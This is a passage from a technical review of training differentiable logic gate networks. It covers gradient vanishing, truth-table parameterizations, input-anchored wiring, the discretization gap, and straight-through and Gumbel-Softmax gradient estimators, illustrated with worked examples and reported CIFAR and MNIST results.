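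Gates that nearly copy an input still lose information in the forward pass. With the numbers above, each layer moves a value about 11% closer to 0.5, so after 40 layers a 1 has become 0.505. Rüttgers and colleagues argue that this loss helps early in training. When both inputs of a deep gate are near 0.5, all four truth-table rows are about equally likely, so the four entries receive nearly the same correction and the gate keeps copying. The early layers settle first, their outputs move closer to 0 or 1, and the later layers then begin to specialize. Measurements after 100, 200 and 500 training batches showed values moving away from 0.5 in the early layers first, then in the later ones.

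A comparison at 80 layers supports their explanation. A network whose gates each start near either AND or OR keeps its values close to 0 or 1 from the beginning, so all its layers can change at once. It reached 27.6% accuracy on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, but hardening cut this to 18.6%. Hardening lowered the pass-through network's accuracy from 29.0% to 28.3%.

### Four numbers in place of sixteen

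Sixteen logits are more than a unit with four truth-table entries needs. Their probabilities must sum to 1, so they can vary in fifteen independent ways, and eleven of those leave the output unchanged for every input. Rüttgers and colleagues remove this redundancy by training the entries directly. Each unit has four trainable numbers, and a function such as the sigmoid turns each number into an entry between 0 and 1:

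output = ω00(1 − a)(1 − b) + ω01(1 − a)b + ω10 · a(1 − b) + ω11 · ab

This form can express every mixture that the sixteen logits can. Changing a near-copy of A into AND means lowering one entry, ω10, from nearly 1 to nearly 0. With sixteen logits, the logit for AND has to rise from far below the logit for "A" to above it.

In their experiments, they replaced the sigmoid with (1 + sin x)/2, which gave slightly better accuracy. The sigmoid flattens out for large positive or negative inputs, so an entry can get stuck there, whereas a sine wave keeps rising and falling.

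Hardening also becomes simpler, because each truth-table entry is rounded to 0 or 1 separately. Suppose a sixteen-logit unit has probabilities 0.4 for "A", 0.3 for "B" and 0.3 for OR. Its expected outputs on rows 00, 01, 10 and 11 are 0, 0.6, 0.7 and 1. Rounding them gives 0, 1, 1, 1, which is OR, the nearest Boolean function. The usual rule picks the most probable gate, "A", which wrongly outputs 0 on row 01.

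Other four-number descriptions exist. *WARP Logic Neural Networks* (2026) represents false and true as −1 and +1 and writes each gate as

g = θ0 + θ1·s + θ2·t + θ3·st

where s and t are the two inputs. "Copy s" has θ1 = 1 and the rest 0, XOR has θ3 = −1 and the rest 0, and AND has θ0 = −1/2 and the others 1/2. Like the truth-table form, this needs only 2^n numbers for a gate with n inputs. For six inputs that is 64 numbers instead of about 18 quintillion.

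Rüttgers and colleagues trained networks with six-input gates. After 250,000 steps, accuracy on the training images was 73.5%, compared with 46.1% for two-input gates, but accuracy on new images was only slightly higher, at 33.9% compared with 32.5%. The six-input network matched the two-input network's best result in 8.4 times fewer steps, but each step took about eight times as long.

For ordinary two-input gates, they report these gains over sixteen logits:

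- The model has four times fewer trainable numbers.
- In an 80-layer network, the new form needed 26,000 steps to pass the best accuracy of the old form, which had taken 222,000 steps, or 8.5 times as many.
- The backward pass was up to 1.86 times as fast. They measured this at 80 layers with one image per batch, and the advantage fades with the large batches normally used in training.

The reduction in steps is the most useful of these. It is also specific to one very deep network and one target accuracy.

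Initialization affects the gradient far more than the number of parameters does, so Rüttgers and colleagues overstate their evidence when they call the redundancy the root cause of vanishing gradients. When the four entries started at random values near 0.5, the slope was again a difference between similar numbers, and the gradient norm still fell to 10⁻¹⁶ after 40 layers. The old sixteen-logit gate with pass-through initialization passes on about 90% of the gradient per layer, which leaves more than 1% after 40 layers. The best results came from combining both remedies.

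### Does depth help once gradients survive?

Rüttgers and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-100 by replacing each layer with several. The table shows their results at five times the original depth, which is 20 layers for the fully connected network. Every network used pass-through initialization.

| Network | Training images, soft | New images, soft | New images, hardened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected, sixteen logits | 36.4% | 28.2% | 28.2% |
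| Fully connected, four numbers | 42.1% | 30.3% | 30.2% |
| Convolutional, sixteen logits | 52.2% | 36.5% | 29.0% |
| Convolutional, four numbers | 68.7% | 39.3% | 38.2% |

The four-number gate is better in every column, but in the convolutional network most of its advantage appears only after hardening. The two soft networks differ by 2.8 points and the hardened ones by 9.2. The deep sixteen-logit network had learned something useful, but rounding destroyed much of it. In the fully connected network, hardening made almost no difference with either method.

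The new gate stopped extra depth from doing harm, but the added layers still brought little benefit. In another comparison by Rüttgers and colleagues, the hardened four-number network scored 28.5% at 20 layers and 28.3% at 80. They suspect that the fixed random wiring and the coarse encoding of the input are the cause.

They also tried forcing a growing share of gates to copy their input permanently. This gave more stable gradients than pass-through initialization, but accuracy on new images fell from 27.4% to 26.3%, so a strong gradient evidently isn't enough to improve accuracy.

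### When signals from different outputs mix

An and colleagues make that argument directly. They trained deep networks with pass-through initialization and the straight-through estimator, which uses hard gates in the forward pass and the slopes of soft gates in the backward pass. They measured how far each layer's parameters moved instead of the raw gradient, because Adam rescales gradients before using them. The updates stayed large in nearly all layers, but randomly wired networks still became less accurate as they got deeper.

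They attribute this to random wiring, which mixes the signals from different outputs. A gate feeds two gates in the next layer on average, about four in the layer after that, and so on. In a network with 12,000 gates per layer, a gate some twenty layers before the end can therefore affect most of the outputs. Those outputs belong to different classes, and each may require a different change to the gate.

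To measure this, An and colleagues split the gradient of each hidden gate into contributions from the individual output gates. The contributions sum to the ordinary gradient. They define two quantities:

- Gradient coverage is the share of sampled hidden gates that receive a usable contribution from at least one sampled output, among the gates connected to such an output.
- Gradient purity is the size of the summed contributions divided by the sum of their sizes, taken over the usable contributions.

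For one parameter, contributions of 3 and −2 give a purity of |3 − 2| / (3 + 2) = 0.2. Contributions of 3 and 2 give a purity of 1, and so does a single contribution of any size.

A contribution counts as usable if it is larger than 10⁻¹² and larger than one hundred-thousandth of the biggest contribution to that gate. The biggest contribution always meets the second condition, so a gate is uncovered only if every contribution is at or below 10⁻¹². Low coverage is therefore a form of vanishing gradient, measured separately for each output.

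They measured both quantities in 100-layer CIFAR-10 networks. With random wiring, many early gates received no usable contribution. Splitting the gates into separate groups for each class restored coverage, but outputs within a class still pulled in conflicting directions, so purity stayed below 1.

These measurements come from newly initialized networks, so they don't show how the signals change during training. Low purity also isn't necessarily a fault. The summed gradient is still the correct slope of the loss, and a purity of 0.2 may only mean that a change would help some outputs and hurt others. This trade-off arises in any unit that affects several outputs, including in ordinary neural networks. Stronger evidence for the mixing argument has to come from changing the wiring and seeing whether accuracy improves.

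### A private path and a fresh input bit

An and colleagues did this with what they call an input-anchored network. Gate i in each layer takes one input from gate i in the previous layer and the other directly from the encoded image:

h_i (new) = g_i(h_i (old), x_k)

Here h_i is the bit carried along path i, g_i is the gate that training selects, and x_k is one bit of the original input. Each path runs from the first layer to a single output gate without meeting another path. Training also selects each gate's input bit from 32 randomly drawn candidates. The rest of the design, including the sixteen gates and the final count of ones, stays the same.

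Every hidden gate in this network can affect only one output, so its purity is 1 by construction. Its full coverage had to be measured, since a long path could still have lost its signal. The table shows accuracy on CIFAR-10, averaged over five runs.

| Gates per layer | Layers | Total gates | Random wiring | Four-number gate, reimplemented | Private path and input bit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
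| 12,000 | 4 | 48,000 | 50.6% | 50.2% | 53.6% |
| 12,000 | 10 | 120,000 | 50.5% | 50.9% | 54.3% |
| 12,000 | 50 | 600,000 | 50.2% | 45.4% | 56.1% |
| 12,000 | 100 | 1.2 million | 48.7% | 38.9% | 56.4% |
| 12,000 | 150 | 1.8 million | 47.9% | 22.7% | 56.5% |
| 128,000 | 4 | 512,000 | 57.0% | 54.0% | 57.3% |
| 128,000 | 80 | 10.24 million | 55.7% | 52.1% | 59.6% |

Going from 4 to 150 layers lowers accuracy by 2.7 points with random wiring and raises it by 2.9 with private paths, though nearly all of the gain comes in the first 50 layers. The same pattern appeared on CIFAR-100 and MNIST. An and colleagues also trained a simple linear classifier on the output of each layer to see how easily it could recover the class. The classifier's accuracy declined in later layers with random wiring but kept rising with private paths.

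The column for the four-number gate conflicts with the results of Rüttgers and colleagues, who found no such collapse at 80 layers. An and colleagues couldn't find an official implementation, so they wrote their own and trained it without the random crops and flips used in the original experiments. They present their version as a reference for their own comparison, not as a reproduction. The collapse is also much worse in the narrow networks than in the wide ones. Someone would need to run the original code at these sizes to resolve the conflict.

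Private paths help, but they are probably not the main reason for the improvement. An and colleagues tested a version that kept the direct input bit but let each gate choose its hidden input from 32 gates in the previous layer, so paths could merge again. At 50 layers, accuracy fell only from 56.1% to 55.1%, still about five points above random wiring. Between 4 and 50 layers, this version improved by 1.4 points, compared with 2.5 points for private paths.

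Part of the advantage could come from learning which input bits the gates receive, which the randomly wired network can't do. An and colleagues therefore tested a version in which each gate has one fixed, randomly assigned input bit. Its accuracy was low at shallow depth but improved substantially with more layers. Accuracy also generally rose with depth when they dropped pass-through initialization or the straight-through estimator, in one case from about 51.1% at 4 layers to 54.0% at 100. Feeding input bits into every layer may explain this, because the layers near the output can learn from the image even if little signal reaches the early ones.

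The extra layers do little computing for their number. In the trained 100-layer CIFAR-10 circuit, 88.4% of the gates after the first layer only copy the bit on their path. Another 11.4% combine it with an input bit, or about 11 combining steps per path. An output gate therefore depends on roughly a dozen input bits on average, while one in a four-layer randomly wired network can depend on at most 16. An and colleagues see the copying as useful because it preserves a result until a later gate combines it with an input bit.

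The wiring also limits what a path can compute. No path of this kind, however long, can compute "(a and b) xor (c and d)" for four independent input bits, although three ordinary gates can. Fixing any one of the four bits leaves the output undetermined. The last gate on the path therefore can't be an AND or an OR with an input bit, because one value of that bit would determine the output. The gate can only copy the path's bit, invert it, or XOR it with an input bit. Removing the gate leaves a shorter path with essentially the same function to compute, and the argument repeats back to the first gate, which reads only two bits and can't compute a function that depends on all four. The network can partly make up for this by counting votes from thousands of paths. But the benefits of depth in circuit theory come from later gates combining intermediate results from several earlier ones, which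 the gates on these paths don't do.

The comparison also holds width fixed, so deeper networks have more gates, as An and colleagues acknowledge. In their table, the 150-layer network with private paths uses 1.8 million gates and scores 56.5%, while a randomly wired network with four wide layers uses 512,000 gates and scores 57.0%. Extra width was the better use of a limited number of gates here. But width has limits too. *Overcoming Kernel Redundancy for Scaling Logic Gate Networks* found that simply adding more trees of gates to a convolutional network did not improve its accuracy on CIFAR-10.

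## How are gradients estimated when the gates are hard?

A relaxed network trains as a mixture of gates, and hardening discards most of that mixture. The discretization gap is the difference in accuracy between the soft network and its hardened version.

The unit from the earlier worked example, with probabilities of 0.5 for AND, 0.3 for OR and 0.2 for XOR, shows how the gap arises. On the input bits 1 and 0 it outputs 0.5, but hardening turns it into an AND gate, which outputs 0. If the correct output is 1, the squared error rises from 0.25 to 1, even though both discarded gates output 1.

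In whole networks the gap depends on the data. Yousefi, Plesner and colleagues (2025), in *Mind the Gap*, trained the standard soft network with six layers of 64,000 gates on several image collections and averaged five runs:

| Data | Training images, soft | Training images, hardened | New images, soft | New images, hardened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 100.0% | 100.0% | 98.33% | 98.16% |
| FashionMNIST (clothing) | 99.02% | 98.17% | 90.37% | 90.0% |
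| CIFAR-10 | 100.0% | 100.0% | 52.04% | 50.72% |
| CIFAR-100 | 83.44% | 80.39% | 23.86% | 23.1% |

These gaps are small, but deeper networks can have much larger ones. For example, the 80-layer network in the previous section fell from 27.6% to 18.6%.

Neural architecture search, which uses gradient descent to choose the parts of an ordinary neural network, has the same problem. Engineers can retrain that network's weights after choosing the parts, but Yousefi and colleagues point out that logic gates have no weights left to retrain, so the gap remains.

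Using hard gates during training makes the forward pass match the finished network. But the logits then have no usable gradient, so the training method has to estimate one.

### The gradient to aim for

Suppose the unit draws one gate at random, according to its probabilities, every time it runs. Its expected loss is

J = Σ p_i · ℓ_i

where ℓ_i is the loss when the unit draws gate i. In the example, AND has a loss of 1 and the other two have a loss of 0, so J = 0.5. J changes smoothly with the gate logits z_i, and it approaches the loss of the hardened unit as one gate takes nearly all the probability. Its slope is

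∂J/∂z_i = p_i · (ℓ_i − J)

which gives 0.25 for AND, −0.15 for OR and −0.10 for XOR. Gradient descent therefore lowers the logit for AND and raises the other two.

This average is quick to calculate for one unit, but for a network of G units it runs over 16^G combinations of gates, so any practical method has to approximate it. The bias of an estimator is the difference between its average and the exact gradient. Its variance measures how widely the estimates scatter across random draws. Averaging more draws reduces the effect of variance but leaves the bias unchanged.

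### The fully soft gradient

The 2022 method of Petersen and colleagues avoids sampling. With g_i for the output of gate i and h for the output of the mixture, its logit slopes are

∂L/∂z_i = δ · p_i · (g_i − h)

Here δ is the slope of the loss with respect to the unit's output. In the example, δ = 2(0.5 − 1) = −1, and the three slopes are 0.25, −0.15 and −0.10, the same as for the expected loss.

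This agreement is a coincidence. For a unit that outputs a random bit with mean h, the expected squared error is

J = (h − y)² + h(1 − h)

where y is the target. The soft loss contains only the first term. The missing term is the variance of the random bit, which penalizes indecision, and its slope happens to be zero at h = 0.5. At h = 0.8 the expected loss still has a slope of −1 with respect to h, but the soft loss has a slope of only −0.4. Soft training therefore loses much of its pull towards a definite gate before the unit has settled.

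The soft gradient has no sampling variance and is the correct gradient of the soft loss. It is a biased estimate for the hard network, because a soft unit can lower its loss by outputting a value between 0 and 1. For example, if each input bit value appears equally often with target 0 and target 1, a soft output of 0.5 always has a squared error of 0.25, while any hard gate is wrong half the time and has an average squared error of 0.5.

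### The score-function estimator

An unbiased estimate needs only a random draw and the loss that follows. Since the slope of p_k equals p_k times the slope of ln p_k, the gradient of J is itself an average over draws. After drawing gate k, the estimate is

ℓ_k · (1 − p_i) if i = k, and −ℓ_k · p_i otherwise

*Learning to Compose Task-Specific Tree Structures* (2017) traces this approach to Williams's REINFORCE algorithm of 1992, and notes its high variance and slow convergence.

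In the example, half of the draws select AND and give the estimate 0.5, −0.3, −0.2. The other draws select OR or XOR, whose loss is 0, and give zero for all three logits. The average is 0.25, −0.15, −0.10, which equals the true gradient. But the estimate for AND's logit is either 0.5 or 0, so its standard deviation is 0.25, as large as the slope.

Adding 10 to every loss doesn't change which gate is better, but the estimate for AND then jumps between 5.5 and −5, although its average is still 0.25. Subtracting a typical loss, called a baseline, before multiplying removes this noise but not the noise from the other gates. In a network with three million units, each unit multiplies its own term by a loss that depends on three million simultaneous draws, so a low loss is only weak evidence that this unit drew a good gate.

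The advantage of the score-function estimator over the alternatives is that it doesn't use the slope of a gate or of the loss, so it works with hard gates and any loss.

### The straight-through estimator

Bengio, Léonard and Courville proposed the straight-through estimator in 2013. Its forward pass is hard and its backward pass is soft, so for a unit whose most probable gate outputs g*, the logit slopes are

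δ* · p_i · (g_i − h)

where δ* is the slope of the loss at g* instead of at the mixture h. In the example g* = 0, so δ* = −2 and the slopes are 0.5, −0.3 and −0.2, twice the exact values.

If the probabilities of AND and OR are swapped, OR becomes the most probable gate. The forward output is then 1 and the loss and δ* are both 0, so the straight-through estimate is zero for every logit. The exact slopes are 0.21, −0.15 and −0.06, because a random draw would still select AND 30% of the time. Straight-through therefore stops adjusting the logits on this example once a gate with the correct output is the most probable, however small its lead, and a few contrary examples may flip the choice back.

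The errors come from using the slope of the loss to estimate how much the loss changes when an output flips. Changing the output from 0 to 1 lowers the squared error by 1, but the slope is −2 at an output of 0 and zero at an output of 1, so the estimate is too large at the first and too small at the second. This bias should be much smaller in a real classifier. Yousefi and colleagues divide each class's count by 100 before the softmax, so one output gate changes a score by only 0.01, and the loss is nearly linear over such a small step.

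Shared signals are another source of bias. If both inputs of an XOR carry the same bit, the output is always 0. When that bit is 1, the slope with respect to each input is −1, and backpropagation adds the two slopes to get −2, even though flipping the bit doesn't change the output.

Recent work on logic gates often uses this estimator without random draws. *Fully Trainable Deep Differentiable Logic Gate Networks and Lookup Table Networks* applies it to both the gates and their learned wiring, and reports stable training up to ten layers with a high learning rate and with constant gates excluded from the candidates. The 150-layer networks of An and colleagues also use it.

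### Gumbel-Softmax, soft and hard

Gumbel noise offers a way to draw a gate at random while keeping a path for the gradient. For each gate, take a random number u between 0 and 1 and compute

G = −ln(−ln u)

Adding independent standard Gumbel noise to each logit and choosing the gate with the largest total selects gate i with exactly its softmax probability p_i. This result goes back to Gumbel's work in 1954.

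Choosing the largest total still has no useful slope. In 2016 Jang, Gu and Poole, in *Categorical Reparameterization with Gumbel-Softmax* (2016), and Maddison, Mnih and Teh, in parallel work on what they called the Concrete distribution, replaced it with a softmax:

w_i = e^((z_i + G_i)/τ) / Σ_j e^((z_j + G_j)/τ)

At a low temperature τ nearly all the weight goes to one gate, and at a high temperature the weights even out.

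There are two ways to use these weights. The soft version sends the weighted average of the gates forward, so it still trains on a noisy mixture. The straight-through version sends the winning gate forward and uses the soft weights only for the gradient. Both multiply the slope of the loss by w_i · (g_i − h_w)/τ, where h_w is the noisy mixture's output. The soft version takes that slope at h_w, while the straight-through version takes it at the winning gate's output.

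Two draws of noise illustrate the difference. The logits are the logarithms of the example's probabilities, −0.69, −1.20 and −1.61, and τ is 1. In draw A the noise is 1.0, 0.2 and 0.1, so AND has the largest sum of logit and noise. In draw B the noise is 0.1, 1.2 and −0.3, so OR has the largest sum.

| Method | Forward output | Slope for AND | Slope for OR | Slope for XOR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact gradient of the expected loss | – | 0.25 | −0.15 | −0.10 |
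| Fully soft | 0.5 | 0.25 | −0.15 | −0.10 |
| Score function, AND drawn | 0 | 0.50 | −0.30 | −0.20 |
| Score function, OR or XOR drawn | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Straight-through, most probable gate | 0 | 0.50 | −0.30 | −0.20 |
| Soft Gumbel, draw A | 0.30 | 0.29 | −0.18 | −0.11 |
| Soft Gumbel, draw B | 0.67 | 0.14 | −0.12 | −0.02 |
| Straight-through Gumbel, draw A | 0 | 0.42 | −0.26 | −0.16 |
| Straight-through Gumbel, draw B | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

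Straight-through Gumbel also gives zero gradient when it draws a correct gate. But even when OR is the most probable gate, the unit sometimes draws AND, which incurs a loss and lowers AND's logit. Because of this sampling noise, the updates continue until wrong gates are rarely drawn, whereas plain straight-through stops updating as soon as the right gate is the most probable.

*Beyond ReinMax* (2026) reports that lowering the temperature τ in the straight-through version usually reduces bias but increases variance. At a very low τ, one weight is almost 1 in nearly every draw, and the slope is almost zero. The slope is large only when two gates nearly tie. The frequency of these near-ties is roughly proportional to τ and the slope they produce is proportional to 1/τ, so the average slope stays finite while the variance grows as τ falls.

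### Gumbel noise in a network of three million gates

Youngsung Kim applied straight-through Gumbel-Softmax to logic gates in 2023, producing what later papers call stochastic logic-gate networks. The review *Advances in Logic Gate Networks* (An, Kim and Joo) credits stochastic and convolutional designs with better generalization. Yousefi and colleagues made the most detailed study of how the method affects the gap.

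One experiment compared training with and without straight-through Gumbel-Softmax on CIFAR-10, using networks with 12 layers of 256,000 gates and up to 48 hours on a graphics processor. The Gumbel network needed 4.75 times fewer steps to match the soft network's best hardened accuracy. Each step took about 5% longer, so the Gumbel network reached that accuracy 4.5 times as fast. The soft network was still improving when its time ran out and might have gone higher, so the speedup applies only to matching the best accuracy it had reached by then.

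The Gumbel method reduced the discretization gap by 98%. Among soft networks of 6, 8, 10 and 12 layers, deeper networks had larger gaps that took longer to shrink. The Gumbel networks had a small gap at every depth.

Yousefi and colleagues also report that the share of "unused" gates fell from 49.81% to 0.00%, but the term is misleading because it refers to how undecided a unit is between gates. They measured this by the unit's entropy, −Σ p_i ln p_i, which is 0 when one gate is certain and 2.77 when all sixteen are equally likely. The example unit above has an entropy of 1.03, and a freshly initialized unit averages about 2.27. They called a trained unit unused if its entropy was above the 2.5th percentile for freshly initialized units, so 97.5% of the units in an untrained network count as unused.

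"Unused" means that a unit is about as far from settling on one gate as it was before training. After hardening, it still computes a gate, and later gates use its output. A unit can also settle completely on a gate and contribute nothing. In the last layer of the Gumbel network, the most common gate was True, which always outputs 1. The distribution of gates was nearly identical for all ten classes, so these constants mostly add the same amount to every score. Yousefi and colleagues suggest removing them.

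The undecided units in the soft network were mainly in its early layers. That network started from random logits, and the previous section showed that little gradient reaches the early layers with this initialization. Pass-through initialization would have been a stronger baseline, and the comparison doesn't show how much of the Gumbel method's advantage would remain against it.

### Choosing the temperature

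Yousefi and colleagues trained the same 12-layer network at nine temperatures. The last column shows how many training steps it took to come within 1% of the highest accuracy at that temperature.

| Temperature τ | Highest accuracy | Final accuracy | Steps needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 54.7% | 54.6% | 972,000 |
| 0.05 | 56.6% | 56.4% | 602,000 |
| 0.10 | 57.4% | 57.0% | 632,000 |
| 0.15 | 57.4% | 57.1% | 518,000 |
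| 0.20 | 56.6% | 56.3% | 472,000 |
| 0.25 | 57.3% | 56.8% | 440,000 |
| 0.50 | 57.3% | 57.2% | 530,000 |
| 1.00 | 57.8% | 57.5% | 918,000 |
| 2.00 | 49.0% | 48.0% | 1,342,000 |

Accuracy barely changed between temperatures of 0.05 and 1, but training time varied by a factor of two. Training was fastest at 0.25, and accuracy was slightly higher at 1. The gap was small at every temperature, including 2, where accuracy was almost nine points lower, so a network can have hardly any gap and still classify poorly.

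In another experiment, they kept the noise but removed the hard forward pass, which leaves soft Gumbel-Softmax. Restoring the hard forward pass slowed training slightly and reduced the gap further.

### Does the noise work by flattening the loss?

Yousefi and colleagues explain their results through the curvature of the loss. If the loss rises steeply around the trained logits, a small change such as hardening can do a lot of damage. If the surrounding region is flat, hardening should be safer. Their central lemma describes the average loss under Gumbel noise:

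E[L(softmax((z + G)/τ))] = L(softmax(z/τ)) + (π² / 12τ²) · tr(H) + O(1/τ³)

L is the loss as a function of the gate probabilities. The Hessian H is the matrix of second derivatives with respect to the scaled logits z/τ, and its trace tr(H) is the sum of the curvatures along each logit. On this account, minimizing the noisy loss also favors lower total curvature, and this effect is stronger at lower temperatures.

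The proof expands the loss around z/τ to second order. Gumbel noise has a mean of about 0.577, but adding the same number to every logit doesn't change a softmax, so the terms containing this mean vanish. The variance of the noise is π²/6, which the factor of one half in the second-order term turns into π²/12. The lemma assumes that the loss has continuous second derivatives that change at a bounded rate.

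The lemma's mathematics is sound, but it assumes a soft forward pass, while the method that produced the headline results used a hard one. With a hard forward pass, the unit selects the largest value of z_i + G_i. Dividing every total by the temperature τ doesn't change which one is largest, so the forward loss doesn't depend on τ.

The expansion is also least reliable where the claimed effect is strongest. At τ = 0.1, the scaled noise has a standard deviation of about 13, which is enough to move nearly all of the softmax's weight from one gate to another. There is no reason to expect a second-order expansion to be accurate for noise that large. The expansion is more reliable at τ = 2, but the predicted smoothing is weak there.

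Yousefi and colleagues measured curvature in the trained networks. They estimated the trace from 200 random directions and found that it fell as the temperature fell, as the lemma suggests. But the trace was negative, and a more negative trace doesn't mean a flatter surface. They acknowledge that the theory relies on simplifications and that the gap is still not fully explained.

In *Align Forward, Adapt Backward*, Kim (2026) tested the explanation by separating the noise from the hard forward pass. Kim divided the total gap into a selection gap, from replacing a mixture with one gate, and a computation gap, from replacing that gate's smooth formula with its truth table. The computation gap is zero when the inputs are bits. For unrounded inputs of 0.6 and 0.6, however, a soft AND outputs 0.36, while rounding them first gives 1.

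The table shows the peak selection gap in six-layer networks trained on MNIST images converted to bits, at a temperature of 2:

| Forward pass | Without noise | With Gumbel noise |
|---|---|---|
| Mixture of gates | 24% | 40% |
| One hard gate | 0% | 1% |

Adding noise to a mixture made the gap larger, and using a hard forward pass removed it with or without noise. Plain straight-through has no selection gap because it uses the same gate in training and deployment. Kim concludes that matching the training and deployment forward passes closes the gap, and that curvature isn't needed to explain it.

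His result for noisy mixtures partly conflicts with the experiment by Yousefi and colleagues, in which noise alone seemed to help. They used a temperature of 1, while he used 2. The higher temperature turns probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 into 0.42, 0.32 and 0.26, which leaves the mixture further from any single gate. This difference may explain part of the conflict. Both studies found that the hard forward pass helps.

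A hard forward pass may also explain the faster training. When the inputs are bits, a gate has a slope of −1, 0 or 1 with respect to each input, and the slope is nonzero for half of the sixteen gates. Each gate feeds two later gates on average, so in a random network about one of the two passes the gradient back at full strength. In a soft network, the slopes of opposite gates cancel, which weakens the gradient. Sampling a single gate avoids this, which helps most when the network starts from random logits.

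### When the temperature is too low

With a hard forward pass, temperature affects only the backward pass. Kim calls this decoupling, because changing the temperature doesn't create a gap between the trained network and its discretized version. In a mixture, lowering the temperature concentrates the weights, which reduces the gap but also makes the gradients small.

Temperature still matters when the forward and backward passes are separated. In the example unit, plain straight-through gives AND a slope of 0.5 at a temperature of 1, but the slope falls to 0.12 at 0.1 and to about 0.0015 at 0.05. Very high temperatures are also a problem because they spread the gradient over all the gates. Kim's analysis of a single unit predicts that the number of steps needed to settle is proportional to the temperature.

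In his experiments, straight-through Gumbel fell from about 98% accuracy to about 50% at low temperatures, whereas the noiseless version stayed stable. The rare, large slopes described above may be the reason. An optimizer such as Adam can scale up small, steady gradients, but a few huge ones raise its estimate of the typical gradient size and make its ordinary steps tiny. Yousefi and colleagues saw no drop that large, even at a temperature of 0.01, so the collapse must depend on more than the temperature.

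Kim's remedy, CAGE (confidence-adaptive gradient estimation), sets the backward temperature according to the units' confidence. The temperature starts high, so that many gates receive a gradient, and falls as confidence rises. Combined with noiseless straight-through estimation, CAGE reached over 98% accuracy on MNIST and over 58% on CIFAR-10, with no selection gap at any temperature he tested.

*Improving Discrete Optimisation Via Decoupled Straight-Through Estimator* (2024) had already tried separate temperatures on CIFAR-10 logic-gate networks, using a low one in the forward pass to make the choice of gate nearly certain and a high one in the backward pass to spread the gradient. The trained networks used the sixteen gate types more evenly than networks trained with the other estimators compared. This suggests that fewer gates received too little gradient, but a good circuit need not use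 every gate type equally often.

### Where hard selection does worse

Committing to a gate early can be a mistake. *Differentiable Logic Synthesis* (2026) compared ways of routing signals through a set of Boolean building blocks. Straight-through Gumbel stalled at 88.5% accuracy because it settled on a poor assignment and couldn't recover. ReinMax, a refinement of straight-through, and Sinkhorn routing both reached 100% within 100 steps. Sinkhorn routing keeps a soft table of weights and normalizes its rows and columns while the temperature falls.

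The router stalled because its search found a poor solution. The paper presents the stall as evidence of the discretization gap, but that is a different failure, because a router that already makes hard choices during training loses little when it is hardened. A soft method commits later, so it had more time to find a better solution. The problems were also small and exact, so a perfect solution existed and a soft mixture could sharpen into it.

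*Recurrent Deep Differentiable Logic Gate Networks* (2025) found similar evidence on a larger task. In a logic-gate network for translating text, Gumbel-Softmax consistently did worse than the version without noise. Recurrent networks apply the same gates repeatedly to a sequence, so random choices may disturb them more than they disturb an image classifier. The paper suggests that deterministic selection suits logic gates better.

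So no estimator is best for every network. A hard forward pass reliably closes the gap, but the effect of noise on accuracy varies with the task, the temperature and the design.

### Soft operations that survive rounding

Wright's ∂𝔹 nets, from 2023, keep soft values during training but use operations that give the same result whether one rounds the inputs or the output. The nets are said to harden with no loss of accuracy.

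With the product rule, rounding a gate's inputs can give a different result from rounding its output. The soft AND of 0.6 and 0.6 is 0.36, which rounds to 0, but rounding the inputs first gives 1. Gödel's minimum gives the same bit either way, because the smaller of two numbers is above one half exactly when both are. For example, min(0.6, 0.6) = 0.6, which rounds to 1. The maximum works the same way for OR. If every operation in a circuit has this property, rounding at the start and rounding at the end give the same bits, however close to one half the values in between are.

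The guarantee covers individual bits, but the class scores can still favour a different class after rounding. Suppose the outputs for one class are 0.6, 0.6 and 0.6, and those for another are 0.95, 0.95 and 0.1. The soft sums are 1.8 and 2.0, which favours the second class. After rounding, the first class wins by three votes to two. To harden without loss, a design must therefore make its final decision from rounded values too. The minimum and maximum, which allow lossless rounding, also send a gradient to only one input at a time, so learning can be slower or less reliable.

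### Why closing the gap doesn't by itself raise accuracy

The selection gap is the difference in performance between a hardened network and its own soft version, so it can close either because the hardened network improves or because the soft one gets worse. A network trained with a hard forward pass has no selection gap even before its first training step, when its predictions are no better than chance.

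A better gradient estimator would often add little accuracy anyway. In the six-layer CIFAR-10 network at the start of this section, hardening lowered accuracy on new images by 1.31 percentage points. Even without that loss, the network would have misclassified nearly 48% of them. The hardened network classified every training image correctly, so most of its errors on new images came from poor generalization, which a better gradient estimator doesn't directly address.

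Gerlach (2026), in *Task-Aware Discretization of Differentiable Logic Gate Networks*, makes the distinction exact. Take the loss of the hardened network and subtract the loss of the best hard network that could have been built with the same wiring. The difference is the sum of three terms:

- the loss of the best soft network minus that of the best hard one, which is never positive because the soft networks include all the hard ones
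- the loss of the trained soft network minus that of the best soft network, which is never negative
- the loss of the hardened network minus that of the trained soft network, which is the discretization gap measured in loss

The last term can be zero while the total is large. Training then reached a soft network that hardens perfectly into a mediocre circuit.

Gerlach also proves that a hardened network can fall short of the best circuit by a fixed amount even when its soft version is the best possible and every unit is arbitrarily close to certain. In the networks that show this, each unit becomes more certain as the network grows, but the number of units also grows, so their small deviations can add up.

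Suppose a class score is the sum of 1,000 output gates, each with a 99% probability of being False and a 1% probability of being True. The soft score is 10. If another class scores 5, the soft network chooses the first class. Hardening turns all 1,000 gates into False, so the first class's score drops to 0 and the network chooses the other class. Drawing each gate at random from its probabilities would usually give a score between 7 and 13. Hardening does worse here because it rounds every gate in the same direction.

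A better rule would choose gates by their effect on the loss. One could fix the units one at a time, each time choosing the gate that gives the lowest expected loss when the remaining units are drawn at random. The final circuit's loss is guaranteed to be no higher than the average loss of a random draw. In the example unit, this rule would choose OR or XOR, while the usual rule chooses AND. But computing the expected loss exactly requires averaging over exponentially many circuits.

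Gerlach therefore estimates the effect of choosing gate k from a slope that backpropagation has already computed:

score = average of δ · (g_k − h)

This score is the slope for the gate's logit, divided by the gate's probability. In the example, the score is 0.5 for AND and −0.5 for OR. The soft loss would rise by 0.75 with AND and fall by 0.25 with OR, so the score gives the correct direction of each change but not its size.

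He tested the score on two convolutional logic-gate networks trained on CIFAR-10, with five runs of each. He fixed one unit at a time, left the rest soft, and measured how the loss changed. A unit's entropy was a poor predictor of the damage from fixing it to its most probable gate, whereas the score for that gate predicted the change well, usually including its direction. But picking the gate with the best score often failed, and some choices that the score predicted would lower the loss raised it substantially. The slope predicts the effect of the most probable gate well because that gate usually changes the unit's output only slightly. The gate with the best score may change the output a great deal, and the slope can be badly wrong over that distance.

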